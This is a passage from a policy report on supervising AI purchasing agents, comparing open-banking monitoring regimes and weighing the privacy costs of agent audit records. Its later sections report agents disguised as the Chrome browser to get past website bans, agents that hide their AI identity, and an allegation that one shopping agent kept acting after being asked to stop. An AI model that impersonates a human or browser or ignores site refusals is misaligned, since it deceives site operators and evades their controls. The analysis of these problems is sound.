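The banks supply these numbers themselves, but outsiders can test some of them. From June 2023 to July 2024, APIContext and another firm sent about eight million test calls to 29 UK banks. Finextra's *How did UK open banking APIs perform from 2023 to 2024* reports that performance improved overall but still fell short of what the UK needs to stay ahead. APIContext sells API monitoring, so it has an interest in finding problems, but test calls are still a useful check because the tester knows exactly what it asked for and when.

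These figures don't record individual transactions. Suppose the owner cancels the app's consent on Monday, but a fault at the bank lets the app read her account on Tuesday. The bank's return would count that call as a success, because the bank answered quickly and without an error. To find the breach, the FCA would need the bank's log and the record of her cancellation. The owner might notice it first, because banks and apps offer dashboards that show customers which firms have access.

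Open Banking Limited's *TPP MI Data Reporting Requirements v4.0 Draft 1* proposes that third parties also report data, so that Open Banking Limited can compare their call volumes with the banks'. They would report how many calls got no reply, how many consents customers revoked and how many customers gave up before reaching their bank. The draft does not cover fraud monitoring. Reporting would be voluntary, because the competition order behind open banking requires only the banks to submit to monitoring. The draft acknowledges that small firms may lack the resources to report and that others may consider the data commercially sensitive.

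### Australia collects its figures automatically

Australia's Consumer Data Right requires banks and energy companies that hold customer data to provide an interface called Get Metrics, which the scheme's central register calls to collect their statistics. The scheme's *Get Metrics* page requires the statistics to be complete, accurate and separate for each brand. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission uses them to monitor adoption and assess performance.

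These are still totals, which the Consumer Data Standards call "operational statistics". Like Britain's figures, they therefore can't reveal when an app reads an account after the customer has cancelled. But the regulator's software fetches them directly, so nobody has to fill in a form. The Consumer Data Right publishes the results on a public dashboard that it updates daily. It also publishes a list that includes brands that have reported possible gaps in their own data-sharing systems.

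The standards also show how a common format can change. The register will stop calling one version of Get Metrics on 10 December 2027, and firms can retire that version the same day. An agent protocol could handle new metrics the same way, which partly addresses the concern that common records would be too slow to update.

### Brazil compares both sides of each call

In Brazil's Open Finance scheme, the firm that requests data and the firm that supplies it must both report each request, even if it fails. A central metrics platform compares the reports, and firms whose reports disagree must correct them. This account comes from *PCM*, documentation by Sensedia, a company that sells reporting software. Sensedia says the central bank runs the platform, while Open Finance Brazil's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists the platform as part of the participants' shared infrastructure.

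The platform receives metadata about the call, but not the data that the customer shared. A report might show that the bookkeeping app contacted the bank at 02:00, but not what the owner paid for coffee beans. Open Insurance Brasil, a sister scheme, requires each report to identify both organisations and, if the call concerns customer data, the consent behind it. Such reports are much more useful to an investigator than a daily total.

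Here is how such a comparison could work for calls under four different consents:

| Consent | The app's report | The bank's report |
|---|---|---|
| C-1 | Success | Success |
| C-2 | No reply | Success |
| C-3 | No report | Success |
| C-4 | Success | No report |

Each side reported three calls, so comparing the totals would show nothing wrong. Matching the individual reports shows three discrepancies. The bank's reply to C-2 probably got lost on the way, which would be innocent. The app left out C-3, and the bank has no record of C-4. Those two discrepancies might also be innocent, but someone should ask the app and the bank about them.

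This is possible at a large scale. Open Finance Brazil handled over 102 billion API calls in 2024. The metrics platform first covered payment calls (a few hundred million a week) and later added customer data calls (billions a week).

Brazil also checks the quality of the data, because a bank can have perfect uptime and still send wrong balances. The banks and other institutions that supply 99% of the shared data run the same quality-checking program on their own systems and send the central bank only the results, which contain no customer information. If a firm misses the standard for data quality, availability or several other indicators, the scheme issues a ticket that the firm has to deal with.

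### How a request travels in India

India puts a licensed company, the account aggregator, between the firm that holds the data and the firm that wants it. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) sets the rules in its Account Aggregator Directions, which replaced the previous rules in November 2025.

Suppose the café is in Mumbai, and the owner applies for a loan to buy the grinder. The lender wants to see six months of bank statements. Her permission takes the form of a consent artefact, a standard record with these fields:

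| Required field | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| The customer's identity, with optional contact details | The café owner |
| The kind of information requested | Six months of statements for her business account |
| The purpose | To assess a loan application |
| The recipient | The lender |
| An address to notify every time someone uses the artefact | A web address belonging to the lender |
| Creation and expiry dates | 1 December to 8 December |
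| The aggregator's identity and signature | The aggregator's name and digital signature |

The Reserve Bank can add further fields. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The lender asks for the statements through the aggregator.
2. The aggregator shows the owner what the artefact will contain and tells her about her right to complain. She agrees.
3. The aggregator signs the artefact and presents it to her bank.
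4. The bank checks that the consent is valid, that the dates and use match, and that the aggregator is who it claims to be.
5. The bank signs the statements and sends them to the aggregator in real time.
6. The aggregator checks the lender's identity and passes the statements on.

The aggregator may not store the owner's financial information, use it for anything else or ask for her banking password. The network's technical specifications have the bank encrypt the statements so that only the recipient can decrypt them, and the aggregator delivers them without being able to read them. The Directions don't mention encryption.

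The bank and the aggregator split the logging duties. The bank must log every request and what it did in response, and send this log to the aggregator. The aggregator manages the consents and must let the owner see which ones she gave and who received her information. It must also protect its records from loss and tampering. Together, these records link each consent to each use of it, although the Directions don't specify how long firms must keep them.

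### The Reserve Bank and Sahamati

The Reserve Bank registers aggregators, can inspect them at any time and can cancel their registration. An outside auditor must examine each aggregator's information systems at least once every two years, and the Reserve Bank gets the report within a month of its submission. Under the Directions, the Reserve Bank doesn't routinely receive a copy of every consent, but it can require regular returns.

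Sahamati, the industry body, handles much of the coordination between firms. It applied to become the network's self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that the regulator recognises as having a role in setting and policing standards. The Reserve Bank of India's *Recognition of Self-Regulatory Organisation for the Account Aggregator Ecosystem* (2026) covers this request, and Sahamati's *A New Milestone in India’s Open Finance Journey* announces that the application succeeded.

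The account aggregator network adopted a published price list and consolidated billing on 1 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *Account aggregator network moves to common economic model from Dec 1* (2026). The bills could become another check on the logs, because a lender that pays for data has a reason to count its requests. Aggregators are also due to become interoperable by the end of December, according to The New Indian Express' *RBI allows account aggregator interoperability* (2026). This should be convenient for customers, but it may also leave records of one request with two aggregators.

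### What India's numbers show

By September 2026, customers had given 500 million consents that led to data sharing, according to Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026). They had linked more than 310 million accounts, and more than 1,100 regulated firms were taking part. Sahamati counts 17 aggregators in operation. A month later, Free Press Journal's *RBI To Make Account Aggregators Interoperable, Allow CAS Bank Deposits* reported 338 million linked accounts.

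Most of the public figures come from Sahamati, which represents the industry and has good reason to want them to look good. Even the Indian government's Department of Financial Services uses Sahamati's numbers.

In June, IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem facilitates nearly 3.8 crore financial services in FY26* (2026) reported more than 450 million consents and more than 5 billion data fetches, or about 11 fetches per consent. Most data therefore moves some time after the customer consents, and a supervisor who looked only at consents would miss most of the activity.

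Shortly before the total reached 500 million, Sahamati had counted 1,972 million consent requests, of which 493 million, or one in four, were fulfilled. The rest could include refusals, customers who got confused and gave up, repeated requests and technical failures. Each of these would call for a different response, but the totals don't distinguish between them. Open Insurance Brasil has firms report the stages of each consent request, which shows where customers drop out.

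Early in 2026, monthly data fetches fell 22.5%, from more than 371 million to more than 287 million, while the number of consents kept growing. Sahamati credits its Fair Use standards, which aim to stop firms from fetching data they don't need. This is plausible, but Sahamati is judging its own policy, and a drop in loan applications could have had the same effect. A better test would compare firms that adopted the standards early with firms that adopted them late.

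Uptime, call volumes and consent counts are poor indicators of misuse. A lender that used a misleading screen to get the owner's consent would add one to the number of fulfilled consents, just as an honest lender would.

### What consent records can reveal on their own

A supervisor can learn a fair amount from consent records without seeing any bank statements.

If the café owner complains that the lender kept reading her account after it turned her down, the artefact shows when her consent expired, and the bank's log shows when the lender requested data. If her consent expired on 8 December and the lender's last request came on 20 December, the bank should have refused that request.

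Consent records can also expose patterns at one firm. Suppose most lenders ask for six months of statements and a one-week consent, but one asks for three years of statements and a five-year consent. No single borrower would know this was unusual, but the supervisor could see it from the artefacts alone and then ask the lender what it needs the data for.

Consent records from across the market could show how many customers share data with each firm and whether many revoke consent soon after an app changes its terms.

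But the records stop when the data reaches the lender. The Directions forbid the lender from using the statements for anything the artefact doesn't allow. If the lender copies them into a marketing database anyway, the consent record will look the same, so someone would have to inspect the lender to detect it.

The records also do not prove that the owner understood what she agreed to. The required signature on the consent artefact is the aggregator's, so the artefact is evidence that the aggregator vouches for her consent. AP2 has a similar weakness when the company that runs the agent signs the mandate for the owner, but an Indian aggregator at least holds a licence that it can lose.

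### Lessons for agent protocols

**Purpose codes.** Every Indian consent must state a purpose, which the network's technical specifications express as a number from a short list. This makes millions of consents easy to compare. A mandate could use a code for "business equipment", and the delegation to the sub-agent could use one for "price search only". The £50 deposit the sub-agent paid to reserve a grinder would then stand out, because nobody needs to pay a merchant to search for prices. But the codes would have to be fairly narrow, and supervisors would need to watch for firms that always choose the broadest one.

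When an Indian customer revokes consent, the firm that holds the data has to receive a new artefact. AP2 version 0.2 has no equivalent message. If it had one and the café owner cancelled at 09:30 on the fifth day, her agent's operator would have to tell the credential provider, which could then refuse the £580 payment at 15:10. The message would also leave a record of who knew about the cancellation and when.

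Indian customers can revoke part of a consent too. The café owner might want to lower her limit to £500 or exclude one merchant without starting again. The notification address is also worth copying. If a manipulated agent used one mandate to buy two grinders, a message about each use could let the owner catch the second purchase before it shipped.

With a shared trace identifier, a supervisor could match reports from agent operators and merchants much as Brazil's platform matches calls. Brazil's rule on failed calls is relevant here because an agent that keeps trying to spend £640 under a £600 mandate has a problem even if every attempt fails.

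**Routine metrics.** A supervisor could collect a few totals every day through an interface like Australia's, at far less cost than a central store of every transaction. For agents, useful totals might include:

- the share of attempted payments that exceeded a mandate's limits
- the time between a cancellation and the last payment under the cancelled mandate
- the share of an operator's orders that merchants' reports don't match

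The first of these would need a definition as precise as the FCA's rule for downtime. Otherwise, if an agent tries to pay £640 five times in a minute, one operator might count five attempts and another might count one.

If one operator's agents exceeded their limits ten times as often as the week before, the supervisor could ask that operator for the mandates involved.

### What doesn't carry over

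Consent to share data is much narrower than authority to choose and pay. The Mumbai owner's bank can check the lender's request completely, because the artefact specifies the information and the dates. Software can check that a £580 grinder is within a £600 limit, but not whether the agent chose sensibly from the 40 available. India avoids this problem by forbidding aggregators from supporting transactions, so their record provides no evidence about how to supervise purchases.

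Britain's variable recurring payments come closer, because the customer agrees to limits once and a third party can then make repeated payments within them. In June 2026, there were 7.73 million "sweeping" payments of this kind, which Open Banking Limited describes as moving money between one person's own accounts. Mistakes are usually easy to fix because the money stays with the customer. Commercial versions can pay businesses, such as utility companies, but the customer has normally chosen the business already. The café owner's agent picks the merchant and negotiates the price.

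The chain of firms is also simpler. An Indian aggregator may not use an outside service provider for its aggregation business, so it can't hand the job to the equivalent of a sub-agent, and nobody has to check whether it passed on more authority than it had.

The biggest difference is that everyone in these schemes is registered, as in the Consolidated Audit Trail, while the seller of the 2p price feed isn't in any participant directory. India admits only licensed aggregators and requires firms that receive data to be under a financial regulator. A firm under the Reserve Bank that joins to receive data must also share the relevant data it holds. Brazil keeps a central directory of participants, so when one side's record of a call is missing there, the people running the scheme know whom to contact and can insist on an answer.

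## Limiting what the records reveal about people and firms

Anyone who could reconstruct the grinder purchase would also learn a good deal about the café owner and the firms that work for her. Most of it has no bearing on whether anyone broke a rule. Her bank statement shows a merchant, a date and £580. The agent records could show all of this:

| Record | What a reader could learn | Who might want it |
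|---|---|---|
| The owner's instructions | Her old grinder has failed and she is in a hurry, or she is about to open a second café | Merchants; rival cafés |
| The £600 limit | She would have paid £20 more | The merchant |
| The offers her agent rejected | What each merchant charges and how often it loses | Other merchants |
| Her past orders | Where she buys beans, milk and equipment | Rival cafés |
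| The delegation chain and the 2p payment | Which search service and price feed her agent's provider relies on | Competing providers |
| Trace and parent identifiers, with times | How the provider organises a purchase | Competing providers; attackers |

### Why agent records reveal more than payments

An agent's log can reveal more than payment records, which exist only if somebody pays. Suppose a café is in trouble and the owner's agent asks three insolvency advisers for quotes. If she hires none of them, her bank has no record of the enquiry, but the agent's log contains the question, the date and the replies. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that audit records may also include the agent's reasoning and any data it handled.

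Deleting the most sensitive field from a record may not help much. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an AI agent discussed headphones with a seller's agent, and a separate model estimated from the conversation the most the buyer would pay. In half of the 720 conversations, the buying agent had a description of its customer, such as a consultant who flies a lot, but no budget. The researchers wrote each description to suggest an amount between $50 and $500, and the estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with that amount. When the agent had a secret budget and no description, the estimates rose by only 21 cents for each dollar of budget. Removing the customer's job and lifestyle from the transcript made little difference, because the model could still infer the amount from how the agent shopped.

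The customers were invented, and a real shopper's limit may be harder to guess. Still, a record format that hid the £600 limit but kept the negotiation could partly reveal that limit.

A log can be revealing even if it contains no message content. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, trained a classifier on encrypted A2A traffic, using only which agent contacted which, when, and how much data flowed. It recognised the type of task at six times the rate of chance, though it failed on workflows with shapes it had not seen in training. Traffic between companies' internal services was at least as easy to classify, but that traffic is visible mainly to the company itself. By contrast, 75% of 1,424 agent endpoints in a public MCP registry sat behind Cloudflare, Amazon or Google, so these three providers could observe traffic patterns across many companies. A supervisor with a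 central store of trace and parent identifiers would get a similar view of the whole market, as would anyone who broke into the store.

Even the 2p payment carries more information than the blockchain shows. According to *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026), each payment request includes a web address, a description and a reason, all of which the seller and the facilitator can read. The web address might contain a customer's email address. Stantchev, whose company developed a filter that removes such details, tested it on 2,000 invented requests. About 97% of what it flagged was personal data, but the published scores imply that it missed roughly one item of personal data in six.

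### Whether purchase records identify people

Removing names, the obvious first step, protects privacy less than people expect. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. They found that knowing the shop and day of four randomly chosen purchases was enough to single out 90% of people. Knowing the approximate price as well increased the risk of reidentification by 22% on average.

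Blurring the data protected most people only when an observer knew few of their purchases. With shops grouped into clusters of 350, dates into 15-day windows and only approximate prices, four known purchases singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten singled out more than 80%. A supplier that delivers beans to the café every week would know ten of the owner's purchases within a few months.

In *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015) objected that singling someone out is not the same as identifying them. The card data probably covered only part of the country's population, so someone outside the data could have matched too. An attacker would also need to know where and when the target had shopped, which is hard to learn. The three also thought the anonymisation de Montjoye's team tested was badly done.

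*Comment on “Unique in the shopping mall”* favoured k-anonymity, which blurs or removes details until at least k records share every combination of identifying features. An attacker's chance of picking the right record is then at most 1 in k. The comment used nearly four million hospital records from California because the card data was unavailable. De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on “Unique in the shopping mall”*, replied that such methods fail on modern behavioural data, which the hospital records did not resemble at all.

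Later work has weakened the objection about sample size. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that four location points would single out 93% of 60 million people. *Expanding the attack surface* describes an attack on grocery purchases whose accuracy also fell only slowly as the dataset grew. Other techniques lose accuracy faster. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, give the example of a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. Their model predicts only about 21% in a group of 10,000, so a small trial can badly overstate the risk.

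Outside information has become cheaper to collect. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, removed the names and links from 338 online profiles and asked an AI agent to find the owners. It correctly identified 67% of them for $1 to $4 per profile, and nine in ten of the names it gave were right. All the owners had linked their real identities to their profiles, so they were probably easier to find than most people.

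In July 2026, the European Commission told Alphabet how to anonymise Google search records before sharing them with rival search engines. It had rejected Alphabet's own proposals, which used k-anonymity, because it thought other methods would damage the data less. Two studies then examined data that Alphabet supplied.

Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, found numerous people they could identify with little effort. Two of the three had previously defended anonymisation against de Montjoye's team. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on 98,501 real people and identified 0.094% (about 93), at an average cost of €105 per confirmed match. They judged this risk insignificant because it was below the 0.47% threshold they had set in advance.

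These results are compatible because an attacker can cheaply identify someone in the records, but a competitor looking for one particular café would usually fail. But the search records contained no user identifiers, so nobody could simply look up all of one person's searches. If a store of agent records gave each principal a code, as the Consolidated Audit Trail does for customers, anyone who matched a few purchases to the café owner would also get the rest of her history.

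K-anonymity would reduce that risk by blurring or removing records that look unlike the others. But those are the records a supervisor needs to find unusual conduct.

### Hiding the contents and the links

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several protections for their audit records. None is free for the supervisor.

One way to limit what the records reveal is to put only a hash in the transparency log and keep the content elsewhere. The hash has to cover something an outsider can't guess. There are only 60,000 possible prices up to £600, counted in pence, and a computer could hash them all in well under a second to find the one that matches. The usual fix is to add a random number before hashing. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that AP2's mandates use a format that works this way, called Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens. The format lets someone reveal one field and keep the others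 hidden.

With only a hash, the supervisor can check a document that a firm hands over, but can't recover one that the firm has deleted or search thousands of documents for a pattern. The log still shows that something happened and when.

Another protection is to use a separate identifier for each service. A supervisor can use the label "grinder-7f3" to connect the 2p payment to the £580 order, but the feed's seller and the merchant could also use it to match their records. If the seller saw "k81" and the merchant saw "q52", they couldn't do this, but the supervisor couldn't connect the transactions either unless someone kept a table linking the two labels.

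Firms could also encrypt the common identifier so that only a named auditor can read it. The merchant would store the identifier without being able to use it. However, someone has to choose the auditor before anything goes wrong, and the grinder purchase might later interest a financial regulator, a competition authority or a supervisor abroad. Good encryption also makes the same identifier look different each time it is encrypted, so the auditor would have to collect and decrypt many records before searching them. A thief who stole the auditor's key could also decrypt and search the records.

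The last of these protections applies at a firm's boundary, where the merchant would normally receive the whole delegation chain up to that point. The provider could replace the chain with a single opaque identifier and keep the record linking the two in its own audit store. This protects the provider's methods and suppliers, but the supervisor then depends on the provider for that record, and the provider may be the firm under investigation. If the provider registered a hash of the chain when it made the replacement, the supervisor could detect a substituted chain but could not recover a lost one.

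### Keeping less and opening it less often

Deleting records keeps them from leaking later. The Internet-Draft leaves retention periods to later guidance, so a supervisor would have to set them itself. If operators deleted everything after 90 days, the records needed to investigate a complaint made in the fifth month would be gone. The periods could instead vary with each record's sensitivity. Operators might keep the owner's conversations with her agent for 90 days, and the mandate, the cancellation and the receipts for six years. After 90 days, the supervisor could still establish whether the agent had authority, but not what the owner had told it about her plans.

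Access controls leave the records in place but restrict who can open them. Each request that names a person could require approval from a court or another independent body. Firms could also split a decryption key among five organisations so that at least three must cooperate to use it, so one corrupt official or one break-in wouldn't be enough to decrypt the records. Like records on request, both arrangements work much better for individual complaints than for questions about the whole market.

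A value threshold is simpler. If firms reported only purchases above £1,000, the central store would hold no record of the café owner's grinder. But it would also hold no record of the dealer's 3,000 grinders, because each agent reserves only one and each is below the threshold.

### Adding noise to totals

A supervisor can protect totals with differential privacy, which adds a random amount to each figure to make it harder to tell whether a particular purchase is included. The parameter ε sets the strength of this protection. Adding or removing one purchase can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely, which is about 1.65 times at ε = 0.5. Smaller values of ε protect more.

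One purchase changes a count by at most 1. The standard method therefore draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. The arithmetic is short:

- scale = 1 / 0.5 = 2
- standard deviation = √2 × 2 ≈ 2.8

How much this matters depends on the size of the true figure:

| Question | True figure | Effect of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| How many grinders did agents buy this month? | 48,200 | A typical error of about 0.006% |
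| How many payments by one operator's agents exceeded their limits? | 12 | The reported figure falls between 6 and 18 about 95% of the time |
| Did this agent exceed its limit? | 0 or 1 | The best guess from the noisy figure is wrong 39% of the time |

The noise does not matter for market totals, but it makes the data useless for examining a single case. For small firms, it can hide the difference between 6 breaches and 18, which might call for quite different responses.

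The protection also weakens with repeated queries. If someone asked the same question 100 times and averaged the answers, the standard deviation of that average would be only 0.28, which would reveal the true answer. A supervisor therefore has to limit the number of queries.

The calculated noise is only enough to hide a single purchase. To hide whether a principal, such as a dealer with 3,000 purchases, is in the data, the noise would have to be 3,000 times larger, with a standard deviation of about 8,500.

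The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the supervisor does, it still holds the exact records, and only its published figures are safer. If 30 operators each add noise before reporting, the supervisor never sees the exact counts, but the errors accumulate. The combined error has a standard deviation of about 15, which is still small relative to a total of 48,200.

### Proving compliance without showing the records

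A zero-knowledge proof could let the payment processor confirm that £580 was within the owner's limit without learning the limit. One method works like this:

1. The owner signs a mandate that contains a "commitment" to 600, a scrambled value that hides the number. Her agent's provider can't later pass it off as a commitment to a different number.
2. The processor subtracts the price. Commitments of this kind allow arithmetic, so it gets a commitment to the difference, 20, which it still can't read.
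3. The provider writes 20 in binary, as 16 + 4, and makes a separate commitment to each of ten binary digits.
4. The provider proves that every hidden digit is 0 or 1 and that together they add up to the difference.

If the limit had been £560, the difference would have been −20. No set of binary digits adds up to a negative number, so the provider couldn't have produced a valid proof. With ten digits, the processor learns only that the limit lies between £580 and £1,603.

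In Project Mandala, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the central banks of Australia, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore tried a related idea on cross-border payments. BIS's *Project Mandala* (2024) describes a system that encodes each country's existing rules, such as sanctions screening and controls on capital flows. The system checks a payment against them before the money moves and generates a cryptographic proof of compliance. Fintech News Singapore reports that banks can attach the proof to a Swift message or a central bank's digital currency. The project tested the system on lending between Singapore and Malaysia and investment finance between South Korea and Australia.

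Project Mandala reached the proof-of-concept stage, and one of BIS's aims for the second phase is to measure its benefits. Financial institutions remain responsible for interpreting the rules. Mandala therefore supports the claim that a protocol can carry proofs of compliance, but it doesn't show how much those proofs save or how well they would work for a sub-agent paying 2p.

The main drawback for a supervisor is that a proof shows only what it was designed to show. A proof that £580 is below the limit doesn't show whether the owner had cancelled the day before or the agent had passed over a cheaper grinder. Even if an update pushed up prices across the market, every purchase could still come with a valid proof.

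### The case against building access into protocols

Engineers have argued for decades about official access to communications. The IETF, where Kühlewind and Birkholz submitted their draft, decided in its *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (2000) not to consider requirements for wiretapping when writing standards. Its reasons were mostly practical. National laws differ, so a global standards body is the wrong place to implement them, and a wiretapping feature makes a protocol more complex, which nearly always makes it less secure.

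After Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, the IETF published *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), which commits it to designing protocols that resist widespread monitoring where possible. "Attack" is a technical term here. Designers have to treat well-meaning and hostile observers the same way because a protocol can't distinguish between them.

TLS 1.3, the current version of the encryption protocol that protects web traffic, creates fresh keys for each connection so that someone who steals a server's long-term key can't decrypt traffic recorded earlier. Under previous versions, banks could copy the traffic inside their data centres and decrypt it later with that key to investigate faults, fraud and intrusions. In 2016, while the IETF was still writing TLS 1.3, a US banking group objected that its members would lose this monitoring.

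Supporters of the banks proposed a version in which servers would reuse keys, then one that also required the other party's agreement. Opponents replied that nobody could confine such a feature to data centres, that governments might demand its use elsewhere, and that banks could record what they needed at the endpoints. The banks' side answered that endpoint logs were often missing or incomplete just when something had gone wrong. The working group didn't agree to adopt either proposal, and TLS 1.3 came out in 2018 without them. ETSI, a European standards body, published its own variant for companies that wanted one.

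Breaches of lawful-intercept systems, which phone companies maintain so that police can legally tap calls, have strengthened the opponents' case. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the intercept functions in Vodafone Greece's equipment to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecoms companies and copied, among other things, information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement.

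### Records made by the participants

Supporters of agent auditing can reply that it is nothing like a wiretap. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, each participant records its own behaviour, and no central observer watches the traffic. The IETF's definition of wiretapping supports them, because it applies only when neither the sender nor the recipient knows that a third party is receiving the information. The café owner's provider and the merchant would both know, because they would be making the records.

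The TLS dispute partly supports this reply, since the opponents of decryption recommended recording at the endpoints. But the banks were participants too, wanting to monitor their own systems, and they still lost because others could have used the same feature for other purposes. A common trace identifier has the same weakness. The identifier that a supervisor uses to investigate a complaint could also let a data broker follow the café owner from one merchant to the next.

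The reply also depends on who counts as a participant. The provider knows about the records, but the owner, whom they describe, may not. If her provider forwarded every instruction to a supervisor without telling her, she would be in much the same position as if someone had tapped her phone. She would need clear notice and, ideally, a log of who had looked at her records.

Scale is also a problem. Farrell and Tschofenig are concerned with widespread collection, which is often but not always covert. A central store of every agent's full logs would come close to such collection even if each entry were voluntary, accurate and signed. Hackers who broke into the store could exploit the entries no matter who had written them.

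The distinction is therefore strong when firms keep their own records and release them in response to specific requests. It is much weaker for a standing connection to operators' systems or a central store of detailed logs. For a short central report with no names or instructions, its strength is somewhere in between.

### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

European law asks similar questions about scale and purpose. The tests come from Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and, in a larger group of countries that includes Britain, from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In rough terms, an authority that wants access to personal information has to show that:

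- a clear law allows the access
- the aim is legitimate, such as protecting consumers
- the access is necessary, so that no less intrusive method would achieve the aim
- the benefit is in proportion to the intrusion

A request for the mandate and receipts behind the café owner's own complaint should pass easily. A rule that sent every conversation between owners and agents to a central database would probably fail on necessity, because a report with the product, price and model version would be enough for most market-level purposes.

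The EU's Court of Justice has been strict about blanket collection of data. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications, partly because the directive covered people with no link to any crime and set too few limits on access. The ruling doesn't settle whether the law may require similar records of agents' transactions, because it concerned communications, not purchases, and EU rules against money laundering already require banks to keep transaction records for years.

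A closer precedent is the 2022 case *SS*, in which Latvia's tax authority wanted an advertising website to supply details of car advertisements every month. The court held that data protection law doesn't rule out such requests, but that the authority may ask only for data it needs for a specific purpose, and for no longer than strictly necessary.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits what firms can put in the records. Personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". Stantchev argues that an x402 request containing an email address fails this test unless the operator can show why a tiny payment needs the address. The regulation protects people, so it covers data about a café owner who trades in her own name but generally not a company's business information.

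Firms can avoid these rules only if the data is truly anonymous. Sánchez and colleagues summarise the three criteria for anonymity in the European Data Protection Board's 2026 guidelines: nobody can isolate one person's record, link two records about the same person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data. D'Entremont and colleagues point out that data failing one criterion needs further analysis but isn't automatically personal. Agent records that share a trace identifier would have difficulty meeting the second criterion, because the identifier is designed to link records.

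### The position in the United States

American law gives less protection to records that a company holds about its customers. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but in *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no protected interest in their bank's records of their accounts. By that logic, an American café owner would have little constitutional ground to object if an authority demanded her agent's logs from the operator.

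The court limited this reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police generally need a warrant for phone companies' location records, because the records reveal so much about a person's life and nobody really chooses to hand them over. A full record of what someone asked an agent to do might get the same protection. The counterargument is that people choose to use agents, whereas a phone reports its location without anyone doing anything.

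Congress added some protection for bank customers in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally requires federal agencies to notify a customer before they obtain her records. The act makes exceptions for bank supervisors, and it applies only to financial institutions, so it doesn't cover most agent operators.

The operator also has rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. An agent operator could raise the same objection to a supervisor's automated queries, so the protocol would need to let the operator contest a query before answering it.

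## How activity escapes the record, and what keeps it inside

The café owner's agent doesn't have to use AP2. It can open the merchant's website, sign in to her account, put the grinder in the basket and pay with her saved card. The merchant receives what looks like any other order, and nobody creates a mandate, a delegation record or a trace identifier.

Activity can escape the record in at least six ways. Each can happen innocently, when people use whatever is cheapest or simplest, or deliberately.

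| Gap | Drift | Deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses an ordinary website | The merchant supports no agent protocol | The operator disguises the agent as a person to get past a ban |
| Nobody monitors the payment rail | The feed's seller accepts only direct wallet transfers | A launderer chooses a route with no regulated firm on it |
| The transaction is below a reporting threshold | Data feeds cost pennies | Someone splits a large payment into small ones |
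| Labels are false or missing | A developer leaves a field at its default | A firm poses as a private customer |
| One operator has many identities | A provider gives each agent its own key | A dealer hides behind 3,000 agents |
| A country has no rule | Customers choose a cheaper provider that happens to be abroad | A provider moves there to avoid the rule |

People who drift away from the recorded route will often return if it becomes cheaper or more useful. Those with something to hide won't, so a supervisor has to make the unrecorded route harder to use.

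### Agents that look like shoppers

Many agents don't identify themselves to the websites they visit. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 deployed agents, found no documented disclosure by default for 21 of them. Only seven published the stable labels and network addresses that a website needs to recognise an agent. Six used labels resembling the Chrome browser's and connected over home or local connections. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests, which let sites verify them with a public key.

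D3 Research found much the same in a larger count. eCommerceNews reports that 95.8% of 2,175 known agents gave websites only a name by which to verify their identity.

Some operators hide their agents on purpose, but agents that label themselves honestly can lose access to websites. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) tested fifteen declared identities on the most popular websites and a sample of less popular ones. About one in five sites refused an agent that declared itself as AI. Most of these refusals appeared in no published policy, and they stopped when the agent claimed to be a browser. The test looks reliable because, in a trial run, it found 97% of the differences the researchers had planted and raised false alarms less than 1% of the time.

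At that rate, if the café owner's agent declared itself to 40 merchants, about eight would turn it away. A competing agent that posed as Chrome could compare all 40 and would sometimes find a cheaper grinder. Customers would then have a reason to leave the honest provider.

According to the study, the refusals come from a few intermediaries that act on a name nobody can verify. This makes the problem easier to fix, because a supervisor would need to persuade only a few firms, and signed requests would give those firms something more reliable than a name to check.

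Operators also disagree about whether robots.txt, the file in which a website publishes instructions to automated visitors, applies to agents. In March 2026, Google added an agent to its list of "user-triggered fetchers", which generally ignore the file because a person asked for the page, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*. This reasoning has some merit, since the café owner could have read the page herself, but it could equally justify an agent never disclosing that it is an agent.

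### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading court case concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity for computer fraud. Amazon accused the company of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and of refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

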